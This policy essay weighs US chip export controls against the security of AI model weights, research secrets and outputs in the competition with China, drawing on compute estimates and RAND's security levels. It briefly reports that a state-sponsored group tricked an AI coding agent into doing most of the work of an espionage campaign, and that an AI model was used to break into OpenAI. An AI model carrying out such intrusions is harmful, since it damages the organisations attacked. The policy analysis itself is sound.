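# Chip export controls and software security in AI national security: how much each protects, and whether either is enough

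## What chip controls and software security each protect

The United States tries to keep its lead over China in artificial intelligence mainly through chip controls and software security. Chip controls are export rules that require a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries or companies. Software security protects AI models, and the unpublished research behind them, from theft, copying and misuse. Officials and researchers disagree about which matters more and whether either could work without the other. They disagree partly about facts, but also because the two measures protect different things and because people who argue about "security" often have different aims.

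### How developers make, run and copy models

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, a developer runs large amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Training uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A developer trains a given model roughly once, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and the cost of inference grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. Both training and inference need computing power, or compute, which in practice means time on advanced AI chips.

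A model's weights are easy to carry because even a very large model can fit on a single hard drive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what countries without a leading AI developer can do about their dependence on those that have one, reports that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, they take up 2.8 terabytes. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download the file and, with enough chips, run or alter it. Moonshot cannot recall the copies. The strongest American models are closed, which means that the weights stay on the developer's servers while customers send in questions and receive answers.

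Developers can also use those answers to copy some of a model's abilities, a method called distillation. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the replies (with the step-by-step reasoning, where it can get it) and trains its own model to reply in the same way. Companies openly distill their own large models to make small, cheap versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms. The copier doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights, but still needs chips for the training.

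### Four things a rival may want

| What a rival may want | What it is | How it leaks | What guards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The processors that train and run models | Smuggling through third countries, purchases by foreign subsidiaries, rental of chips in data centres abroad | Chip controls |
| Model weights | The file of numbers that training produces | Hacking, copying by an insider, publication by the developer | Software security, with occasional help from export law |
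| Algorithmic secrets | Unpublished methods that get more capability from the same compute | Staff who change employers, espionage, loose talk | Software security, mostly secrecy inside the company |
| Model outputs | The answers a model gives its users | Ordinary use, through paid or disguised accounts | Software security: rules on who may use a model, and how |

Chips are the only one of the four that a customs officer can hold. The law therefore has to define which chips count as advanced, and it does so with a formula that Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, set out:

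TPP = 2 × M × b

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × M × b, where M is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each number it handles. The formula multiplies by 2 because each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, the threshold in the October 2022 rules.

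Those rules restricted a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same as its restricted chips but had slower connections. The revised rules of October 2023 dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. They added the density test to stop sellers from avoiding the limit by selling several small chips in place of one large one.

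Del Sozzo and colleagues also used TPP to measure how much computing performance the controls withhold from China. At the end of 2025, the best chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip Nvidia could sell to China under that year's rules. The ratio fell to 3.54 once the US government agreed to sales of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. These ratios compare individual chips and don't account for how many each country has. Del Sozzo and colleagues also assume that the controls work and that nobody outside American jurisdiction makes anything comparable.

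Buyers can also get round chip controls by purchasing through subsidiaries or by renting chips in somebody else's data centre, known as remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, dealt with purchases through subsidiaries by announcing a worldwide licence requirement for companies whose ultimate parent is in China (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). Remote access stayed largely open until the bureau's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

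Export law has so far played a small part in protecting model weights. The first control on them came in January 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, and it covered only the most advanced closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski give the threshold as training that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The government never enforced the control. Even if it had, the reach would have been limited, because a licence requirement binds a company that wants to send its weights abroad but does not stop a hacker from stealing them. The developer's own security is the main protection against theft, and nothing protects weights that the developer chooses to publish.

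Algorithmic secrets are even harder to protect, because much of the important knowledge is in people's heads, such as how to structure the network, which data to mix in what order, and which approaches have failed. The value of these secrets is easiest to see in terms of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company learns a method that halves the compute needed for a given result, it doubles its effective compute without importing any chips.

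Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that law can contain this kind of knowledge. They cite the example of strong encryption, which the United States classed as a munition and restricted from export in the 1990s. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had largely lifted the restrictions. They expect experts moving between countries to weaken AI controls in the same way, and they cite Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. The encryption case may be weaker evidence than they suggest, because cryptographers were publishing their results, whereas the leading AI companies now keep many of theirs secret. A secret shared by a few hundred employees is at least possible to guard.

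Outputs are harder to protect than weights, because developers have to show them to paying customers. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. The agencies asked developers to look for suspicious accounts, alter the answers those accounts receive, and share their findings with one another. These measures are up to developers and do not involve export licences.

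Users with access to a model can also misuse it without copying it. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had deceived its coding agent into running an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski repeat an estimate that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The group needed accounts, but no advanced chips of its own or stolen weights.

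### The law behind the chip controls

An export control is a law that forbids people to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or to certain buyers, without the government's permission. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls that apply to AI, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. The bureau explained in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), its announcement of the first chip rules, that these powers extend to certain goods that foreign companies produce and to some activities of American citizens and firms. The reach abroad matters a good deal because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's H200 chip.

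When an export requires a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security can still approve it. The bureau may presume refusal, presume approval, or judge each application on its merits. A change in that starting point can matter as much as a change in the list of controlled goods. The H200 needed a licence for China both before and after January 2026, but that month the bureau changed how it would judge the applications (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

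US approval of a sale also does not guarantee delivery. A House of Representatives committee counted nearly 900,000 AI chips that the US government had approved for China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). They were there because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, had withheld its own approval for large-scale imports.

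The main steps so far:

- October 2022: The bureau restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
- October 2023: The bureau tightens the chip thresholds and closes the route through foreign subsidiaries.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the Diffusion Rule, with chip quotas for most countries and the bureau's first control on model weights.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announces the rule's withdrawal, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).
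- January 2026: The bureau begins to consider H200 sales to China case by case; by November, AsiaOne reports, Nvidia has stopped shipping.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person uses its two most advanced models, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.
- September 2026: NSA, CISA and FBI publish their advisory on distillation.
- November 2026: The bureau extends licensing to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

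A US executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the bureau's November rule calls AI chips "advanced SI semiconductors". The order does not use the term in its older sense of a machine that surpasses the best human minds. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

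### Three aims under one word

When officials say that a control protects national security, they may mean that it keeps American models ahead of Chinese ones. People usually measure this lead by the lag, the time by which one country's best models trail the other's. The Bureau of Industry and Security had this aim in May 2025 when it wrote of maintaining "global AI dominance".

They may instead want to deny a rival a particular dangerous capability, such as designing a weapon of mass destruction or breaking into well-defended computers. That effort fails once the rival has even one model with that capability, however far ahead American models are by then.

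Or they may want to limit how widely a rival can use AI, meaning how many soldiers, factories, hackers or surveillance cameras it can supply with a capable model at once. This depends mostly on how much inference the rival can run.

Officials rarely distinguish among the three. In one October 2023 announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the chip rules by citing next-generation weapons, faster military planning and facial recognition used for human rights abuses. The last two concern wide use at least in part, while the first is closer to a concern about reaching a threshold.

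A test of Kimi K3 shows that the United States can keep its lead in AI while a dangerous skill still becomes publicly available. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of the test, in which the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart examined the model's hacking skills in July 2026. One part used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs the code of web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so with about twenty of the flaws. In another part, on a simulated company network with weak defences, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. Both results show a comfortable American lead, but they differ on whether Kimi K3 had passed the threshold of being useful to an attacker. In July 2026 the harder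 skill was still out of reach for anyone who relied on Kimi K3 alone, but anyone could download a model with the easier one, and a success rate of one in ten is good enough for an attacker who can cheaply try again.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

A control is necessary for an aim if the aim fails without it, whatever else the government does. It is sufficient if it secures the aim by itself, even when the other control fails completely. If either control were sufficient for an aim, the other could not be necessary for it. So if both are necessary for an aim, neither is sufficient. The claim that even the two together are not enough is separate and more pessimistic.

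Each of these statements needs a stated aim, and usually a length of time. If the aim is to keep a lead at the frontier, the answer depends on how far better methods, whether stolen or developed domestically, can make up for missing chips. It also depends on how long the lead has to last, because a control that is sufficient to preserve it for a year may be hopeless over ten.

Chip controls alone look insufficient to deny a rival a dangerous capability, because running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it did, and a single operation may need only a few copies. Software security looks necessary for this aim, at least while only closed models have the capability. It stops being sufficient as soon as the rival can train such a model itself or somebody publishes one.

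The case for chip controls is clearest when the aim is to limit how widely a country can use AI. A government that had copied every American model could still run only as many instances as its chips allowed, including those it bought, rented or made at home.

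## The case for putting chips first

People who put chip controls first argue that governments can control chips more easily than files or ideas, which can be copied any number of times. A chip can only be in one place at a time, very few factories can make one, and officials can count them at the border.

Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University, made an influential version of the argument in 2020, when he described AI as the product of a "triad" of data, algorithms and compute. He saw compute as the lasting American advantage, because few places make advanced chips and governments can control their export. Strategists at the time often talked about data as the main prize, but Buchanan thought it "overvalued and overhyped" as a choke point, according to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper by Gupta and Reddie that is critical of his influence.

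Research on scaling also supported the case for putting chips first. Researchers at Baidu, and later at OpenAI, found that models improve predictably as developers increase model size, training data and compute. Later work on the Chinchilla models showed how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training text. Once developers knew the best split, they could roughly estimate how good a model would be from its compute budget alone.

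Egan (2025) gives a fuller recent version of this argument in *Global Compute and National Security*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Egan writes that data and algorithms "can be copied and diffused rapidly". Chips, by contrast, depend on a supply chain with very few firms at each step. According to Egan, Nvidia has about 90% of the market for the processors in AI data centres, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Nvidia a smaller share, just over 60% of the world's AI compute, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. But TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designs it, so the factories are a narrower choke point than the designers.

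Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the case more bluntly in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the chip research company SemiAnalysis: "Without compute you do not have a seat at the table."

### What a shortage of chips does to an industry

Chinese companies kept producing good models after the controls began, which is the obvious difficulty for this case. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary for the American policy research organisation RAND, Lennart Heim expected China to match American models that year but thought it would be a mistake to judge the controls by that. "It's harder for export controls to affect individual training runs than an entire ecosystem," he wrote.

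He compared compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product by giving it all the lines it needs, but it can't make that product in large numbers or try out many others at the same time. A competitor with ten factories spreads its fixed costs over far more sales and can afford to experiment. Similarly, a country short of chips can still put enough of them into one flagship model, since even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models. The shortage limits how many companies can compete at the frontier, how many models they can train at once, and how many customers they can serve at home and abroad.

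Heim had described how such a shortage makes itself worse in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the start of 2025. A company with too few chips might serve one million users instead of ten million. It then collects less user data and earns less money, so it buys fewer chips for the next round of training. Models that reason at length before answering add to the problem, because a reply that takes ten seconds instead of one occupies the chips for ten times as long.

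Heim also expected the controls to constrain individual training runs more as those runs grew. He estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, and that the Huawei cluster would cost more to power and be harder to engineer.

All this assumes that Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. In the same interview, the historian Chris Miller questioned that assumption because renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States. He said that either China was not short of chips or demand for them was lower than people expected. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in a remark that Egan quotes that money was not his company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Miller's evidence also dates from before long-running AI agents, which use a great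 deal of inference, became common.

### How a lead in compute might compound

Heim's argument is mostly about how widely a country can use AI. Egan adds an argument about staying ahead at the frontier. A company with more compute can run more and longer experiments, which lead to better algorithms that get more out of each chip. The company then has a stronger model, which it can use internally before anyone else has access, for instance to generate training data or help design the next model. It therefore starts each round of development from a better position than the last.

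Egan accepts that better algorithms also help whoever is behind. By her figures, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, so any particular ability eventually spreads. But the leader gets the same savings and can use them to reach a higher level of ability.

The argument depends on where better algorithms come from. Heim considered whether they come from individual insight, and answered that improvements in efficiency often come from large-scale experiments, which require many chips. If insight alone were enough, a country with few chips could develop as many better algorithms as any other.

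Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the square root of 3.5, so most of the extra compute is lost because research is hard to do in parallel. A speed advantage of 1.9 times is still large if it lasts several years.

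A lead in compute carries over much more fully to the use of AI. Parrack puts the national advantage at nine to one, and with equally good models, nine times the compute runs about nine times as many AI workers. The ratio could be higher if both countries use the same amount of compute for research. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left for everything else against China's 0.5, or 17 to 1. If four American companies each matched the Chinese research effort, the ratio would be 14 to 1.

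### How much compute each country has

Nobody has a full inventory of the AI accelerators, or chips built for AI work, in the United States and China. A much-cited estimate comes from *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators and China 4.6 million.

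Harithas used SemiAnalysis data to add up the chips by type and owner. The American total was 13.26 million chips at AI developers and the biggest cloud companies, plus 1.05 million at other commercial data centres. The Chinese total was 2.69 million chips that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market, plus 1.9 million from Huawei. (One heading in the paper gives China 4.8 million, but the parts add up to 4.6 million.) He left out smuggled chips, which he thought too hard to count, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. He also assumed that Nvidia would keep delivering its H20 chip to China through 2025, but by May of that year Heim was writing about those deliveries in the past tense.

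Counting chips also treats weak and strong ones as equal, so Harithas expected the gap in computing power to be wider than three to one. The newest figures support this. The research group Epoch AI used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips have gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same work. China had about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the compute, which implies that the average AI chip in China has a little over half the computing power of the world average.

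| Estimate | What it measures | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, projection for end of 2025 | Number of chips | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3.1 |
| RAND, May 2025 | Computing capacity | 77% | 12% | 6.4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computing power acquired since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% | About 7 |
| Parrack, October 2026 | Computing power | Not given as a share | Not given as a share | About 9 |

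The shares Heim gives work out to a ratio of 6.4, although he writes "roughly 10 times" in the same commentary. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution used a figure of seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026.

The estimates differ partly because some count chips by owner and others by location. American companies own many data centres abroad, so the American share should be larger when counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies alone (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Neither method shows who is using the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large computing clusters, warns that customers can use many of these systems remotely from another country. The study also covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total. An estimate based on such clusters, which Epoch AI published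 in 2025, put China's share at 15%, higher than the customs data do.

Smuggling adds much more uncertainty to the Chinese figure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China computing power equal to that of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's compute, which puts the total near 2 million. The gap between the low and high smuggling estimates is more than half that total. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for China as lower bounds because little information about its computing infrastructure is public.

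Estimates of new production look far more lopsided. David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that American production in 2026 will equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Huawei's will equal 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1 to 2% as much. These figures leave out the chips China can buy. The 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 have roughly the computing power of 600,000 H100s, or nearly a third of what China had at the end of 2025. If Beijing let them in, they would add more computing power than Huawei is likely to produce in 2026.

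### Whether national totals are the right measure

Harithas thinks compute should be the main measure of the competition because he believes the controls were always about AI and only incidentally about semiconductors. He says that without an agreed measure of success, commentators praise the controls one month and condemn them the next. But he also says his own totals leave out the decisive factor: "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are." China needs one developer with enough chips to match the best American one. He thought China could already match a 100,000-chip training cluster and would struggle only when a single model needed millions.

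Harithas disagrees with Heim, who expects China to manage to build the flagship model and cares about everything else. If Harithas is right, the seven-to-one ratio is weak evidence of who will reach the frontier, because a government can make up for having fewer chips by pooling them.

Satellite images give some evidence of how concentrated Chinese compute is. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which relies partly on them, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. That is not far below the cluster Harithas had in mind, but the largest American site, Colossus 2, now has about fourteen times Horinger's capacity. China may have bigger sites that outsiders haven't found, and Harithas suggests that it could hide them among aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity. He also notes reports that Chinese developers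 already train models across several data centres, which would make the size of any one site less important.

### Is compute the yardstick because it is easy to measure?

Gupta and Reddie think the whole discussion rests on a mistaken belief that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on the compute that went into it. They call this belief the "LLM mirage" (an LLM is a large language model). In their account, agencies settled on compute because they already knew how to write numerical thresholds, license shipments and inspect facilities. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, justified its rules by the risk of cyberattacks and of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but it selected models by size and by whether their training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

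Gupta and Reddie point to military systems that fall far below any such threshold. Limits on data-centre chips do little to restrict these systems. Ukrainian forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on processors roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Zhousidun, a Chinese-made dataset, is meant for training models to identify the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

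Gupta and Reddie also make a political complaint. They argue that without a definition of the harm, nobody had to show that a looser rule was safe. When the Commerce Department withdrew the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it cited burdens on industry and relations with other countries but did not address the weapons risks that the rule was supposed to reduce. The decision to allow H200 sales came with a revenue-sharing arrangement.

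Supporters of putting chips first reply that a rule officials can enforce is worth having even if it leaves gaps. Heim says that the controls "do not create absolute barriers" but do impose costs, and Harithas says the goal is to make competing more expensive, not to achieve a perfect embargo. This seems right, within limits. Compute can be both convenient to measure and a real bottleneck. If the aim is to limit how many copies of a large model a rival can run, limiting compute does so almost directly. The examples from Ukraine and Zhousidun count against using chip controls to deny a rival particular weapons, but Heim's argument doesn't depend on that aim.

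Gupta and Reddie would have the government test what AI systems can do and use the results to set its export thresholds. Such tests would give the government a better idea of the danger, but to act on the results abroad it would still need something to withhold, and chips are the best candidate. This reply is weaker against the political complaint, because a threshold with no stated purpose is easy to bargain away. Harithas, who supports the controls, similarly worries that they lack a measure of success.

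Supporters of putting chips first favour chips because files and ideas are so easy to copy, but they acknowledge that a rival can also copy the results of the extra American experiments. Heim called stolen weights "a shortcut" and said that leaks of research secrets completely undermine the export controls. Parrack, who estimates a larger American advantage in compute than most do, calls the lead in AI "functionally illusory" if China can take it by theft or distillation.

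## The case for putting software security first

Supporters of chip controls concede that a lead in compute matters largely because of the models it produces. People who put software security first point out that a model is a file, which a thief can copy without the thousands of chips and great deal of money needed to train it. One successful theft could therefore give a rival a model that chip controls had prevented it from training itself.

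### One theft against years of chip controls

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Costs have risen a good deal since. According to the Israeli news report *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic invest billions of dollars in developing their models.

Running a model costs far less than training it. RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. At that price, the $78 million spent on training GPT-4 would pay for about 12 trillion words of output. Besides the weights, a thief would need only chips to run the model and its architecture (the design of the network), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. How much a country short of chips could do with a stolen model is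 disputed, but it would avoid the cost of training, the most expensive step.

Chip controls also fail more gradually than software security. Each smuggled chip adds only a little to a rival's computing power, so a control that stops most shipments still denies the rival most of the chips. Theft of model weights is closer to all or nothing, because a single copy works as well as the original and the owner can't get it back. According to RAND, the weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had been stolen by 2024.

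This argument has a limit, though. A stolen model stays as it was when stolen, while the developer goes on to train a better one. A rival that catches up by stealing a model has to keep stealing, or learn to make such models itself, to stay level.

### Why unreleased models and research secrets are worth more

This is one reason to worry less about the models that customers already use and more about those that developers keep to themselves. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column from before the July 2025 AI Action Plan, calls the theft of these internal models the real risk to American interests. They are more advanced than anything on sale, and developers build some of them to automate AI research or produce training data, so a thief could use them to make the next generation of models.

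Anthropic disclosed such a model in August 2026. It had no plans to release "Model 2", but its staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) compares its scores with those of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to selected outsiders. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On a broader index of ability, Model 2 was ahead by only about a month of normal progress. A thief would therefore have gained little for general use by taking Model 2 instead of Mythos 5, but might have gained much more for speeding up AI research.

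Algorithmic secrets may be worth even more than model weights in a long competition. Stolen weights give a rival one model, whereas a stolen training method raises the effective compute of every chip the rival owns, including those it makes itself. The rival keeps that benefit in each later training run until its own researchers would have found the method anyway.

A developer's unpublished research can also be dangerous in itself. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the systems that encrypt data (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A rival that stole such a discovery might not need to steal a model.

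Secrets are also harder to protect than weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so moving them is slow and conspicuous. Hardly any staff need to open the file, because they can work with the model through software that doesn't let them copy it. By contrast, an engineer can remember the model's architecture, and RAND points out that many more people need to know it, including researchers who look for improvements and engineers who make the model run efficiently. The same is true of training methods, which a company can't easily withhold from the people whose job is to improve them.

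The known incidents mostly concern this kind of knowledge. The Cipher Brief cites two cases. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how the company designed its AI, and in 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. It also quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company said that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try.

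### RAND's five levels of security

The usual way to describe how well a developer protects its weights comes from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies, then listed 38 ways someone might steal a model's weights. They sorted these into nine categories, which cover a company's buildings, suppliers and staff as well as its computers.

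The experts rated how feasible each of the 38 attacks was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. RAND used the ratings to define five security levels, one for each class. It assigned each defensive measure to the level of the least capable attacker who could plausibly carry out the attack the measure guards against. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

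| Level | Whom it should usually stop | What it demands, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products, sensible login rules, limits on access to sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Good industry practice throughout the company, weights kept only on monitored servers, outside reviews |
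| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying difficult, monitoring for insiders, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage for the weights, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, tighter guarding of the site |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | Protection against attacks that a state designs for one target, with resources few companies could match |

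Level 4 limits how fast data can leave, so a larger model takes longer to steal. If the hardware let out no more than one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than a month to extract the 2.8 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3. The limit would do almost nothing to protect a training method that fits in a short document.

RAND deliberately left such secrets out of its study. A developer could reach level 4 for its weights and still lose its methods through a departing employee. The scale covers only the weights, which are easier to protect than the methods.

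Levels 4 and 5 differ partly in the frequency of the attacks they are meant to stop. Even the most advanced states rarely mount the operations that level 5 is meant to stop. RAND describes level 4 attackers as able to mount theirs more than a hundred times a year. A state with that capacity can target both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it can try again after a failure. If each attempt independently had a one in ten chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

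The numbered levels are also less precise than they look. RAND says its lists of measures are not a complete standard, and its experts agreed much less about what the two strongest classes of attacker could do than about the other three. Those two classes are the ones that matter for competition with China. RAND thought it had more likely underestimated them than overestimated them, because most state operations its national security experts knew of had never become public.

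### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, meaning they could keep out ordinary criminals but could not reliably keep out skilled hackers working for a government. Faisal attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3, which was well below the level needed to protect against China.

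Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, since an outsider can't see every safeguard. But it barely weakens the broader conclusion, which Anthropic had already accepted in its August risk report. In that report, it placed sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers outside the scope of its protections and said that no frontier developer could yet stop them.

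*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on that document, lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of them. It also disclosed that contractors working for its suppliers had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, then a restricted model, for about two weeks. Most of that time passed before Anthropic discovered the access, and it then shut the contractors out within 90 minutes. They did not reach the weights.

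Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in July 2026 (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026).

This doesn't prove that a state has stolen a frontier model, but it makes the lack of a known theft less comforting, particularly as RAND found that most intrusions by sophisticated groups go unnoticed for years. Anthropic also expects the danger to grow, because it is using more data centres, some better protected than others, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as developers make it harder to copy a model through its answers or to use one under a false name.

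### What the government could do

It seems unreasonable to leave a company to defend itself against a state. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government should treat the security of leading developers as a national responsibility and no longer as a private business decision.

The Cipher Brief column sets out what this might involve. American intelligence agencies would look for foreign operations against AI developers and warn the companies, through classified briefings where necessary. Security agencies would publish voluntary guidance on protecting internal models, and the government would help set up a centre where developers share information about threats. The president would declare AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector, like energy, and put one agency in charge of helping it.

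The column also recommends that officials know what the companies' unreleased models can do, so that they don't first learn of an important model after China has stolen it. This recommendation has little to do with guarding files.

Intelligence about attackers is probably the most useful item on the list, because a company can't collect it alone. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen also wants developers to have access to classified threat assessments and government expertise. The critical infrastructure label looks less useful. RAND observed that foreign agencies can already penetrate several kinds of American critical infrastructure, and concluded that the requirements and resources for those sectors don't consistently protect them against states. AI developers would therefore need more help than power companies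 get.

Government networks are not reliably safe either. US officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The breach shows why developers might need the government's help against such an attacker, but it also makes it hard to believe that this help would be enough.

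It may be a long time before anyone reaches level 5. When Anthropic (2026) introduced a new version of its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that robust protection against states was "currently not possible" and would require help from the national security community. In 2024, RAND had called for investment to begin immediately, but more than two years later two of the richest developers were still around level 3.

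### What high security would cost

The main drawback of better protection is slower research. Rosen told the Financial Times that it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting what employees can see. Mehta notes that such measures could slow model development. Researchers borrow outside code, compare results with colleagues and run experiments on the newest models, and each of these takes longer if it needs approval or has to happen on a separate machine.

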